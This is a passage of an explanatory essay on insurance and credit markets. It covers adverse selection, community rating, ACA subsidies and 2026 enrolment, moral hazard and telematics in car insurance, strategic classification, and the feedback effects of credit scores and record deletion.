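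After New York stopped letting insurers price small-firm coverage by age, coverage in those firms fell, and the people who still had it were older. Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, found almost identical changes in Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and in Connecticut, which still allowed pricing by age. They also compared small firms with large ones, which the new rules didn't affect. For 1991 to 1996, they estimated that the effect on coverage was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which rules out a collapse but not a fall of a couple of points.

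The kind of insurance people had did change. The share of insured small firms that offered an HMO rose by about 25 percentage points in New York and hardly changed in the other two states. Buchmueller and DiNardo regard an HMO as less insurance because it limits the care a patient can use. On that view, the result is close to what Rothschild and Stiglitz predicted.

New York's records also show how easily an insurer could mistake this for a death spiral. The state kept an index of customers' expected costs based on their age, sex and family size. Between 1993 and 1996, the index rose from 1.076 to 1.089 for the non-profit Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, from 0.923 to 0.972 for other traditional insurers, and from 0.926 to 0.963 for HMOs, but only from 1.000 to 1.001 for the whole market. People who switched to HMOs were probably younger than the customers they left and older than the ones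 they joined, which would have raised both averages. The same thing happened at Harvard in the first year, when the average age was 46 for employees who switched, 50 for those who stayed in the generous plan and 41 for those already in HMOs.

Community rating causes more adverse selection in some markets than in others. Curto (2022) studied private policies that supplement Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans over 65, by comparing people who lived within 25 miles of a border between states with different pricing rules. Community rating led to substantial adverse selection in this market. Perhaps healthy people find it easier to go without a supplement when they already have basic cover.

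### When cautious people buy more

In all of these models, the people at highest risk want insurance most. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, tested this assumption on long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and care at home. They used a survey in which 5,072 Americans, with an average age of 78, estimated how likely they were to move to a nursing home within five years. The survey later recorded who moved.

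People knew something about their own risk that insurers did not. Among people whom an insurer would have rated as equally risky, those who thought they were more likely to enter a nursing home were more likely to do so, and also more likely to have insurance. Yet insured people entered nursing homes no more often than uninsured people with the same assessed risk, even though this pattern should have made them more expensive to insure.

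Finkelstein and McGarry argue that some people buy long-term care insurance because they expect to need care, and others because they are careful. People who always wore a seat belt were about five percentage points more likely to be insured than others with the same assessed risk, and three points less likely to enter a nursing home. Wealthier people showed a similar pattern. They have more reason to insure because Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pays for long-term care only after patients have spent nearly all their savings. Economists use the term "advantageous selection" when low-risk people buy more cover.

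The evidence about seat belts is suggestive at best. Once Finkelstein and McGarry controlled for everything insurers ask on their application forms, the difference in nursing-home use between people who wear seat belts and people who do not shrank to about two percentage points, which could be due to chance. With the same controls, insured people still did not use nursing homes more than uninsured people.

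Advantageous selection could have prevented the five-person spiral. If the two people who were cheapest to insure had been anxious enough to pay $350 each, nobody would have left at $300. Advantageous selection may also explain why people who buy life insurance and people who buy annuities, which pay an income until death, both live longer than average. Longer lives are good for life insurers but bad for insurers that sell annuities. Finkelstein and McGarry suggest that cautious or wealthy people are more likely to buy both products.

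Insured people can also claim more because insurance changes what they do, which economists call moral hazard. A simple comparison of claims by people with more and less cover therefore can't establish adverse selection or, if it finds no difference, rule it out.

### Counting losses instead of people

In 2008 the actuary Guy Thomas argued that some adverse selection can be good. He reasoned that if insurance exists to compensate people for their losses, insuring a high-risk customer serves that purpose more than insuring a low-risk one. He proposed measuring "loss coverage", the share of a population's expected losses that insurance pays for.

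*Insurance Loss Coverage Under Restricted Risk Classification* (Hao, 2018) illustrates the idea with 1,000 people. Of these, 800 have a 1% chance of a loss each year and 200 have a 4% chance, so each group can expect 8 losses a year. When premiums match risk, half of each group buys insurance. The other two rows show what might happen if insurers had to charge everyone the same premium.

| Pricing | Low-risk people insured | High-risk people insured | Total insured | Expected losses insured (of 16) |
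|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums match risk | 400 | 100 | 500 | 8 (50%) |
| One premium, few low-risk people leave | 300 | 150 | 450 | 9 (56%) |
| One premium, many low-risk people leave | 200 | 125 | 325 | 7 (44%) |

In the middle row, fewer people have insurance, but insurers pay for more of the losses because 50 more high-risk people can afford coverage.

Actuaries usually reply that the outcome in the middle row won't last, because when an insurer doesn't classify its customers properly, low-risk people keep leaving and the premium keeps rising. Hao answers that many markets work well with restrictions on classification, such as the European ban on charging men and women different premiums and Britain's limits on the use of genetic tests. He also shows that a single premium raises loss coverage if a 1% increase in the premium always reduces purchases by the same percentage in both groups,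 and that percentage is below one. By his measure, total welfare rises too.

The dispute depends largely on how people respond to prices, which differs from one market to another. In the five-person example the actuaries are right, since all $1,500 of expected costs are insured under individual premiums and only $900 under the common premium. Thomas's argument holds only if many high-risk people go without insurance when they have to pay for their own risk. Hao meets this condition by assuming that only half of them buy at that price.

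### Mandates and subsidies

A government can stop this process by requiring everyone to buy insurance. All five people then pay $300, and the premium stays there because nobody can leave. The cheapest person to insure pays $175 more than the cover is worth to them, and the second cheapest pays $50 more. Akerlof made a related case for Medicare. He argued that private insurers might be unable to afford to sell policies to older people even if every older person were willing to pay the expected cost of their own care.

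A mandate backed by a small fine only slows the spiral. With a $60 fine for being uninsured, the $100 and $200 people still leave, one after the other, but the $300 person now stays, and the premium settles at $400 with three people insured. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 combined limits on how insurers could set premiums with a requirement to have insurance. A policy essay from the health-care foundation NIHCM describes both the fear of a death spiral behind that requirement and the worry that it was too weak. Congress later cut the federal penalty to zero from 2019, but marketplace enrollment still grew from roughly 11 million people in 2020 to about twice that in 2025. The Miami Herald reports that researchers attribute the growth to larger subsidies.

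A flat subsidy of $175 would cut the $300 premium to $125, which even the person with the lowest medical costs among the five would pay. The Affordable Care Act's subsidies go further by limiting what a customer pays for a standard plan to a percentage of income. If sicker customers push premiums up, the government pays most of the increase, and healthy people with subsidies have little reason to leave. The enhanced subsidies that began in 2021 extended this protection to people earning more than four times the poverty level and capped their payments at 8.5% of income.

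Mandates and subsidies can keep people insured, but they don't necessarily protect competition. Kong, Layton and Shepard (2023) show in *Adverse Selection and (un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets* that insurers may still undercut one another so much to attract low-risk customers that few can stay in the market. Cutler and Reber recommend paying plans more for sicker members, which would give plans less reason to compete for healthy ones.

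### Who left in 2026

KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) reports that the number of people with paid-up marketplace insurance fell by 12% when the enhanced subsidies expired, from 21.8 million in February 2025 to 19.2 million a year later. Sign-ups fell by only 5%, but many people who signed up didn't pay. New Mexico was the only state to replace the lost subsidies in full and the only one where enrolment grew, by 14%. In Ohio and Oklahoma, enrolment fell by 32%.

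The average monthly premium before subsidies rose from $619 to $741, and the amount customers paid themselves rose about 58%, from $113 to $178, according to federal figures reported by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. Keeping the same plan would have cost an average of 114% more, KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* reports. Much of the difference is probably because people switched to cheaper plans with less cover, as many New Yorkers did after 1993.

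The Trump administration attributed the fall to its efforts to stop improper and fraudulent enrolment, Healthcare Dive reports. Those efforts may account for part of the fall, and they could have had more effect in states that use the federal website, where enrolment fell by 15%, than in states that run their own marketplaces, where it fell by 6%. But they don't explain what happened in New Mexico, and in a KFF survey eight in ten people who had changed or dropped their marketplace cover gave cost as a reason.

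Covered California's *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits* reports a 9% fall in enrolment. Middle-income Californians who had lost their subsidies cancelled at twice the previous year's rate, and so did Black customers in the state, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Emerging State Data Paint a Bleak Picture of 2026 Marketplace Enrollment*. The people who cancelled could afford less than those who stayed, but were not necessarily healthier or sicker.

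Enrolment counts don't measure health, so the evidence that healthier people left comes mainly from projections. Wakely projected ranges for the fall in enrolment and for how much sicker the remaining customers would be. If the low ends of those ranges go together, and the high ends do too, the people who left would have cost roughly 14% to 19% less than average. At Harvard, those who left cost 20% less. In the five-person example, the pool shrank so quickly because the first two people to leave cost half the average.

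## Do premiums and scores make people behave differently?

A driver with full insurance pays nothing towards the repair when she scrapes a parked car, so she has less reason to be careful than a driver who would have to pay. This effect is called moral hazard, and it differs from adverse selection because it involves insurance changing what people do once they have it.

Insurers try to counter moral hazard with experience rating, which bases a customer's premium on her own past claims. Most car insurers in Europe use a version called bonus-malus, in which the premium falls after a period without claims and rises after a claim. The driver then pays part of the cost of an accident through higher premiums later.

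Drivers can respond to premiums and scores in several ways that look alike in an insurer's records but don't all make the roads safer. Suppose that after an insurer introduces experience rating, claims per 1,000 drivers fall from 50 a year to 40. The drivers may have had ten fewer accidents, or they may have had just as many and paid for ten repairs themselves. If the insurer also scores how people drive, a driver can improve her score without becoming any safer, perhaps by making her late-night trips in someone else's car.

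### Do surcharges make drivers careful?

Simply checking whether drivers have fewer accidents after a surcharge can't show whether the surcharge changed their behavior. Bad drivers have more claims, so they get more surcharges, and they go on having more claims. An insurer could therefore wrongly conclude from its records that surcharges cause accidents.

Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Dynamic Insurance Data*, avoided this problem by looking at the timing of claims. In the French system they studied, each claim makes the next one more expensive, so a driver who responds to premiums should become less likely to claim after each one. Among drivers with exactly two claims in a year, if each driver's risk never changes, the wait before the first claim is equally likely to be longer or shorter than the wait between the two, for good and bad drivers alike. If the first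 claim makes drivers more careful, the second wait should usually be longer. Using tests based on this reasoning, they found no evidence of moral hazard in French car insurance.

Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Better Safe than Sorry?*, using about 123,000 contracts from the late 1990s at a Dutch insurer with 20 premium classes. A driver in class 8 paid 50% of the base premium. The following year she would pay 45% after no claims, 80% after one and 120% after two. On a base premium of €1,000, the first claim would cost her €350 in the next year alone.

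The Dutch scale is useful to researchers because a claim affects drivers' incentives differently. A driver near the bottom has less to lose from a second claim than from a first, since her premium can hardly go higher. A driver near the top has more to lose from the second. The timing of claims mostly fitted this pattern, but few drivers have two at-fault claims in a year, and most of the simple timing tests were inconclusive. A more elaborate test, which calculated what a claim would cost each driver in future premiums, showed clearly that drivers made fewer claims when claims cost them more.

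That test assumes that drivers look ahead and understand the scale, and some surely don't. It is still fairly good evidence that people respond to experience rating. But the test measures claims, and a driver can have an accident without filing a claim.

### Losses that drivers keep to themselves

The Dutch insurer's customers had to report every insured loss, but could withdraw a claim within six months and keep their discount. Drivers withdrew 2,463 of 34,491 at-fault claims, or about 7%. Withdrawals were rare in the lowest and highest classes and common in the middle ones, where a first claim raised the premium most. If drivers had withdrawn only claims too small for a payout, the share should have been about the same in every class. The 7% excludes losses that drivers never reported.

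Drivers near the top of the scale also tended to make larger second claims than first claims. Abbring and colleagues take this as a sign that these drivers stopped reporting smaller losses after one claim, when another would cost them more. They conclude that at least some of the moral hazard they found was a change in reporting. It is hard to tell from an insurer's files how much of the rest was safer driving.

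Actuaries call this reluctance to claim "hunger for bonuses", and recent work calculates how far it should go. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium*, model drivers who compare the payment they would get for a loss with the extra premiums they would pay for reporting it. The simplest case has two classes, and anyone who reports a loss pays a surcharge the following year. If all insurers charge the same, a driver should hide any loss below

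b = δ × s × P

where P is the normal premium, s is the surcharge as a share of it, and δ is a discount factor, slightly below one because the surcharge comes later. With a premium of $1,000, a 25% surcharge and a discount factor of 0.97, she should pay for anything under $242.50 herself. Only one year's surcharge counts, because her class the year after that depends on what she reports next year.

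Real scales usually keep premiums high for longer after a claim, which raises the loss above which reporting is worthwhile. In the model in *To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026), a driver in the expensive class has to go a set time without reporting a claim before her premium falls, and each report restarts the wait. A driver with a month left to wait therefore loses more by reporting a dent than one who has just begun.

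A premium can be right even if drivers don't report all their losses, because the insurer pays only for the losses they report. But it is right only under the current rules. If a rival insured the same drivers and promised never to raise their premiums after a claim, it would receive more claims than their records would lead it to expect, even if they drove as before.

### Drivers who know they are being watched

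Some insurers now measure driving directly with a phone or a device in the car, a practice known as telematics. By 2017, insurers with over 60% of the American car insurance market offered some form of it. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) examines one insurer's programme in 22 states, using records of more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016. New customers could choose to plug in a device for up to six months. It recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and the insurer used the results to adjust their later premiums.

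Jin and Vasserman compared each monitored driver's claims while the device was in the car with her claims after it came out, and subtracted the change over the same periods among customers without a device. Claims were 23% lower during monitoring. Drivers kept the device in for only 142 days on average, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full six months would reduce claims by about 30%. Unreported losses are unlikely to explain much of the drop, because the figures cover only liability claims, which involve damage or injury to someone else.

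Monitored drivers were also safer to begin with. During the first six months, they averaged 0.014 fewer claims than unmonitored drivers with similar characteristics. The change in their behaviour accounts for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%, and the rest comes from safer drivers signing up. An insurer that attributed the whole difference to its device would have overstated the device's effect by more than half.

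The effect measured here is the part that disappeared when monitoring stopped. An insurer that based renewal premiums only on claims from the monitored months would therefore have charged 23% too little. The driving scores were a better guide to later claims, although everyone may have driven more carefully while monitored. After monitoring ended, drivers with the best fifth of scores had about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and those with the worst fifth had about 40% more.

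The study was not a randomised trial, and people who volunteer for monitoring may find it easier to change how they drive than people who refuse. More than a quarter of those who started dropped out, nearly all during a two-month period when the insurer was telling them what discount to expect. The 30% figure is therefore probably too high for drivers in general, as Jin and Vasserman acknowledge.

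*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) used daily readings from a similar programme, which gave discounts for good scores but never added surcharges for bad ones. About 40,500 of 135,500 new customers enrolled. The device beeped whenever they braked hard. After six months, enrolled customers were braking hard 21% less often, though they drove just as far.

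The average driving score rose from 62.05 in the first week to 67.87 in the last, but here too, about a third of the rise came from lower-scoring drivers dropping out. About 35% of participants had left by the last week, and those who stayed had started with an average score of 63.92. The 21% figure comes from comparing drivers with their own earlier readings, which largely avoids this problem. But nobody knows how these customers drove before they enrolled, and they may already have been driving more carefully than usual in the first week.

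Drivers improved more in states with higher premiums, where a percentage discount is worth more money, so the beeping was probably not the only cause. The published version of the study, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, also links greater improvement to negative feedback. Whether these drivers became safer is less certain, because a driver can avoid braking hard either by keeping her distance or by going through an amber light when she should have stopped. The drop in liability claims that Jin and Vasserman found is better evidence that risk fell.

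Some insurers now want to use driving scores to change how people drive as well as to set prices. Cevolini and Esposito (2022), in *From Actuarial to Behavioural Valuation*, interviewed managers and data analysts at Italian insurers and their software suppliers. The insurers combine a driving score with the usual actuarial one, and the industry is experimenting with coaching drivers instead of waiting for them to make a claim. Cevolini and Esposito interviewed only the companies, so their interviews can't establish whether the coaching works.

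### The healthy employees who signed up

Workplace wellness programmes are meant to do for health what telematics does for driving, and one has been tested in a randomised trial. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) enrolled 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois and offered a programme to 3,300 of them, chosen at random. The programme included a health screening, an online questionnaire about health risks and a choice of wellness activities, with payments for taking part.

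Employees who took part in the programme had lower medical spending and healthier habits than those who declined, but this was already true in the year before it began. The researchers also compared everyone who had been offered the programme with everyone who hadn't, and found no significant effect after a year on medical spending, most health behaviours or productivity. Their results were precise enough to rule out 84% of the effects that earlier studies had reported on medical spending and absence from work. Many of those studies had compared participants with non-participants.

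An employer that gave participants cheaper health insurance would therefore mostly reward people who were already healthy. The programme could still save the employer money without changing anyone's behaviour, if it helped to attract and keep healthy employees.

Monitoring seemed to change drivers while the wellness programme didn't change employees, possibly because the insurer rewarded how people drove, whereas the university mainly rewarded participation. It is also easier to slow down for a few months than to lose weight, and a year may be too short for better habits to reduce medical bills. But the driving studies didn't assign people at random, and the Illinois trial is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effects they found.

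### When people know the rule

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification. In the model that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) set out in *Strategic Classification*, an institution publishes a rule for accepting people, and people then change their features if the gain is greater than the cost. Write f(x) = 1 if the rule accepts someone with features x, and f(x) = 0 if it doesn't. If acceptance is worth v to her and changing her features from x to x′ costs c(x, x′), she chooses the x′ that maximises

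v·f(x′) − c(x, x′)

In other words, she does the least she can to be accepted, or nothing at all if even that would cost more than v.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least 60 points. In its old records, 10% of people with 60 points defaulted, and the rate was one percentage point higher for each point below 60. A loan is worth slightly more than $300 to each applicant, and each extra point costs $20 to gain, so anyone who starts with 45 to 59 points will pay to reach 60.

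Whether people become safer borrowers by raising their credit scores depends on what the scores measure. If a score measures emergency savings, someone who saves more does become safer, because savings help people keep up their payments when they lose a job. If it measures how long someone has kept an old credit card open, careful people may score higher, but keeping a card open to raise a score doesn't make someone more careful.

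| Points at the start | Cost of reaching 60 | Default risk at the start | Risk at 60 points if the feature causes repayment | Risk at 60 points if it only correlates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $300 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| 50 | $200 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 55 | $100 | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | $0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With equal numbers of applicants in each row, 10% of those who now have 60 points will default if the points measure savings, and 17.5% will default if the points measure the age of a credit card. In the first case, the lender has gained good customers. The old records are identical in both cases, so the lender can't use them to tell which will happen.

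Hardt and colleagues assume that changing a feature never changes the outcome, as with the credit card. In that case, the lender can protect itself by raising the cutoff to 75. Only people who started with 60 points or more will find it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender approves exactly the people it originally wanted.

### Who pays for a rule that is hard to game

The higher cutoff works because it makes honest applicants pay to raise their scores. An applicant who started with 60 points was always a good enough risk, but she now has to spend $300 on points that do nothing for her ability to repay, and the loan is worth barely more than that to her. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted the "social burden". In the paper's model, an institution that makes its rule more accurate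 by accounting for gaming also increases this burden.

Raising a score can cost some applicants more than others. If each point costs them $30 instead of $20, they can afford to gain only ten points. The lender then refuses those who start with 60 to 64 points, although they are as safe as others it approves. This may be unfair to them, and the lender also loses good customers without seeing the loss in its records.

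Another approach is to choose a rule that makes real effort the easiest way to succeed. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2019) uses the example of a student who can study, cheat in the exam or copy her homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 3 marks to both her exam and her homework, an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 4 to the exam, and an hour of copying adds 4 to the homework. If only the exam counts, cheating adds the most marks. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 6 marks in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 4.

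Changing the weights doesn't always get the student to study. If an hour of cheating added 7 marks to the exam and an hour of copying added 7 to the homework, half an hour of each would add 3.5 to both, which is better than studying whatever the weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can get the student to study, then a simple weighted sum can too. So a teacher who can't find suitable weights needs to measure something else, because a more complicated formula won't help. The same reasoning favours scoring drivers on speed, braking and night driving together, since driving carefully improves more than one of these at once.

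Many institutions keep their formulas secret to prevent gaming. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study told customers which kinds of driving counted but not how it turned that driving into a discount. Secrecy can also prevent improvement, because people who don't know which behavior a score rewards can't set out to adopt it.

Lenders in Kenya use phone records to score people who have no credit history. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment there in which participants installed an app that paid them according to how they used their phones. By varying the payments, the researchers estimated how hard it was for people to change each kind of behaviour. They used these estimates to build scoring rules that relied less on behaviour that was easy to change. When participants knew how they were being scored, the new rules made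 better predictions than rules fitted in the ordinary way.

The experiment is unusual in measuring how hard it is for people to game the rules, which theoretical models only assume. But the participants were earning small payments, not applying for loans, and people might go to much more trouble for a loan they badly needed. The rules were also designed to stay accurate when people tried to game them, so the results don't show whether a published score can make anyone a better borrower.

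## Do credit scores help to cause the defaults they predict?

A poor credit score can make default more likely by making a loan more expensive. On a $10,000 loan repaid over three years, the monthly payment is $327 at 11% interest and $403 at 26%. A borrower who has to pay another $76 a month is more likely to miss a payment when her car breaks down or her employer cuts her hours. The lender reports the missed payment to a credit bureau, her score falls, and her next loan costs even more.

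A lender can also refuse to lend to a borrower with a low score. She can't default on a loan she doesn't get, and she may be better off without a debt she couldn't have repaid. But she may borrow from a pawnbroker instead, or go without the car she needs to get to work and fall behind on the debts she already has. A low score can therefore increase defaults by making credit more expensive, and reduce them by limiting how much people borrow.

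### Separating the rate from the borrower

Lenders' records show that people who pay high interest rates default more often, but this is weak evidence that high rates cause defaults, because lenders charge riskier people more. Suppose a lender charges 11% to a group in which 5% would default whatever rate they paid, and 26% to a group in which 25% would. Its records would show more defaults at the higher rate, even though the rates caused none of them.

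Setting rates at random doesn't fully solve the problem if people see the rate before they apply, because a high rate may deter safer borrowers, just as a high premium deters healthier customers. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman 2009) avoided this by using a South African lender that changed the rate after people had applied.

The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a loan at a randomly chosen rate. It normally charged most clients 11.75% a month. About 5,000 people applied, and loan officers approved 4,348 of them without knowing which rates they would get. The lender's software then gave 41% of the borrowers a lower rate than the letter had promised. The table uses invented default rates to show how this separates the two effects.

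| Rate in the letter | Rate on the loan | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 15% |
| High | Low | 13% |
| Low | Low | 12% |

Everyone in the top two rows accepted the same offer, so the two-point difference between those rows is an effect of the rate they pay. Everyone in the bottom two rows pays the same rate, so the one-point difference comes from who applied. A lender that set only one rate for each person would see a three-point difference and could not tell how much of it came from each cause.

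In the real experiment, people who had accepted a high offer were no more likely to default than people who had accepted a low one, according to a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. Karlan and Zinman found much stronger evidence that the loan's terms affected repayment. They estimate that roughly 13% to 21% of defaults were due to moral hazard, by which they mean the effect of the terms on borrowers' behaviour after signing.

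That estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the interest rate. The lender also told 47% of clients, chosen at random, that they could keep their low rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time. This gave them a reason to repay without making the current loan cheaper, and the estimate may include the effect of that offer. Selection might also matter more among new customers, since the lender already knew that everyone in the experiment had repaid before.

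### Thirty points of interest in Mexico

A larger experiment tested the effect of the interest rate more directly. In *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (2018, revised 2025), Castellanos, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues studied 144,000 customers of a Mexican bank that issued cards to people with little or no credit history. The bank randomly assigned these customers annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% for 26 months from March 2007. The customers already had the card, so the new rate could not affect who applied for it.

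About 19% of cardholders defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the interest rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, whereas regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted an average reduction of 8.6 points. Customers who had held the card for less than a year defaulted twice as often as those who had held it for at least two years, but the lower rate made no difference for them.

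Losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point rate change over the same period. Castellanos and colleagues estimated this by matching the cardholders to social security records and looking at people who lost work when their employers shrank, since these workers were less likely to have lost their jobs through their own conduct. Job loss seems to have had the larger effect because it cost cardholders more money. Default rose by between 0.36 and 0.51 points for each 1,000 pesos a cardholder lost over the 18 months, whether the cause was interest, a higher minimum payment or a lost job.

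These figures can be used to work out how strongly a lender's prices would feed back on themselves. Each extra point of interest raised default by about 0.08 points (2.5 divided by 30). Suppose a lender discovers that a group's risk is one point higher than it thought, and adds one point to the rate to cover the loss. Default rises by another 0.08 points, so the lender adds 0.08 to the rate, and so on. If b is the extra default caused by each point of interest, and k is the interest that the lender adds for each point of default, the total rise is

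1 / (1 − bk)

With b at 0.083 and k at 1, that comes to 1.09, so the lender's response turns a one-point difference in risk into 1.09 points, and the steps quickly become too small to notice. If each point of interest raised default by 0.8 points instead, the same difference would grow to five points.

### Two correct ratings for one firm

This feedback can be much stronger for companies. Some firms have debt with a "rating trigger", which raises the interest they owe if an agency such as Moody's lowers their credit rating. In a 2002 survey by Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having such triggers. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models what happens when an agency tries to rate such a firm accurately.

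The firm's owners pay its interest out of its cash flow and can stop whenever they choose. They will cover losses for a while if they expect better times, but they default if cash flow falls below a certain level. A lower rating means higher interest, which makes the firm less worth saving, so the owners default sooner. The agency sets ratings to match the probability of default, so it has to rate the firm lower if the owners are going to default sooner.

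In Manso's numerical example, a firm's cash flow fluctuates around a long-run average of 1. The firm pays interest of 0.75 with a good rating and 1.3 with a poor one, and the good rating is accurate if the chance of default within a set period is below 20%. With the good rating, the firm usually earns more than it owes in interest, so its owners have reason to keep paying through bad times, and the rating is accurate. With the poor rating, the firm owes more interest than it earns on average, so the owners default much earlier and that rating is accurate too.

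Manso calls these the "soft" and "tough" outcomes. An analyst can find the soft one by starting with the most lenient ratings possible, working out when the owners would default, correcting the ratings to match, and repeating until nothing changes. Starting with the harshest ratings possible leads to the tough one. If both procedures end with the same ratings, there is only one accurate policy. In the example, they end with different ratings. If bankruptcy destroys a fifth of a firm's assets, the expected loss is close to zero under the soft policy and about 10% of the firm's value under the tough one.

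A small piece of bad news can also make the soft outcome impossible, and the rating then falls several grades at once, which analysts call a "credit cliff". After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's explained why it usually ignored rating triggers: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Moody's instead tested whether firms could survive if their triggers were activated. Manso objects that a firm can fail this test and still deserve a good rating, provided the agency gives it one.

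His result that several ratings can be right depends on cash flow tending to return to an average, as in the example. If cash flow drifts with no such tendency, only one rating can be right. The same is true if the interest is fixed, because the rating then has no effect on what the firm pays. Most car loans and many mortgages have fixed rates, so if a household's score falls during such a loan, the lower score affects its costs only when it borrows again.

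In the model, the owners respond to interest payments, but ratings can also have an effect by changing what investors expect one another to do. In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu set up laboratory markets in which a firm's success depended on how many people invested in it. Ratings changed decisions mainly by changing what participants thought other investors would do. Inflated ratings tended to improve results because they persuaded enough people to invest, the reverse of Merton's bank run, in which depositors' fear that a bank will fail causes it to fail.

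### When a bad record disappears

If bad credit records cause defaults, erasing them should make people less likely to default. This can be tested in the United States, where credit bureaus must stop reporting a bankruptcy after ten years, whatever the state of the person's finances at the time.

In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed about 44,000 people who had been through Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court cancels most of a person's debts. Before the bankruptcy record disappeared from their credit files, those with the best scores ranked near the middle of the general population. In the year it disappeared, they moved past another 19% of the population, and their total credit card limits rose by about $1,800. People with the lowest scores gained almost nothing, presumably because the rest of their files still looked bad.

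The improvement in scores was gone within a year. By 18 months, scores were lower than predicted by the old scores, which took account of the bankruptcy. Former bankrupts whose records had disappeared by April 1996 owed $8,208 more in September 1997 than others with the same scores and debts at the start, and they were more likely to be behind on their payments. Musto concludes that removing the record led them to borrow too much.

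His long-run comparison is weaker than his short-run one. It compares former bankrupts with people who had never gone bankrupt, so some of the difference may have existed regardless of what happened to the record. Credit scores also fall automatically when people open new accounts, although that can't explain the missed payments.

Later studies help to show why erasing a record might increase default. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) finds that removing a bankruptcy record raised American car borrowers' scores by 17 points but cut their interest rates by only 0.226 percentage points. If they responded to interest as Mexican cardholders did, that cut would reduce default by about 0.02 percentage points. The amount people can borrow changes more. In 2017, US credit bureaus deleted other public records, such as court judgments for unpaid debts. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information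 in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that card limits rose by 6% for the people affected, and so did their card debt. A bad record had probably been limiting how much many of them borrowed, which also lowered their chance of default.

### Employers who check credit records

A bad record can also affect repayment by making it harder to get or keep a job. In Sweden, employers can see whether a person has an unpaid debt on record, but not how many. Until October 2003, the credit registry deleted each record on 31 December of the third year after the default. It then upgraded its computers and began deleting records exactly three years after the default. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 kept a bad record for almost three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 kept one for three years. The change made no difference for people who defaulted in November.

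*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) compared these groups, using 15,232 past defaulters who had at some point borrowed from a pawnbroker. Earlier deletion raised the share employed all year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 43%. An extra year with a bad record cost about $1,000 in wages, four times what it cost in lost credit.

They think employers were responsible. After deletion, only people with many unpaid debts on file got more credit, but people with few debts gained just as much in employment. This fits the fact that banks knew how many debts a person had and employers didn't. If people had found work because they could now borrow to pay for a car or a training course, those who got no extra credit should have gained less.

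American evidence differs. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* links bankruptcy filings to tax records and finds that removing the bankruptcy record led to a large rise in credit limits but had a precisely estimated zero effect on employment and earnings. The reason it offers is that, once basic facts about a person are known, an old bankruptcy helps to predict trouble with credit but not performance at work. Both results may be right, because the Swedish defaults were three or four years old and the American bankruptcies seven to ten, and Bos and colleagues deliberately studied people with weak ties to the job market.

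### What deletion costs other borrowers

When lenders can no longer see who has defaulted, they treat defaulters and other borrowers more alike. In 2012, Chile made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, by Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, estimates how this changed each borrower's predicted risk. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. The second group made up more of the market, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%.

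The people who lost most were poorer borrowers with short credit histories who had never defaulted. A clean record had been their main way of showing they were safe. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kinds of people they were meant to help. Similarly, after the American deletion of 2017, credit among people with no public record to delete moved away from those in parts of the market where such records had been common.

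The cost of deleting records can be small. For American car loans, *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing bankruptcy records transfers about $19 million a year to former bankrupts and wastes roughly $598,000, or three cents for each dollar transferred. But when a government deletes records to break a self-fulfilling cycle, borrowers who have always repaid pay part of the cost.

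### How lenders respond to a cutoff

Scores affect lenders' behaviour as well as borrowers'. In the American mortgage market before 2007, a credit score of 620 was a common minimum, and lenders could sell a loan to investors much more easily if the borrower scored just above it. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), studied loans to people who had provided little proof of income. Loans to borrowers just above 620 defaulted around 10% to 25% more often than loans to borrowers just below, even though the higher scores should have meant very slightly less risk.

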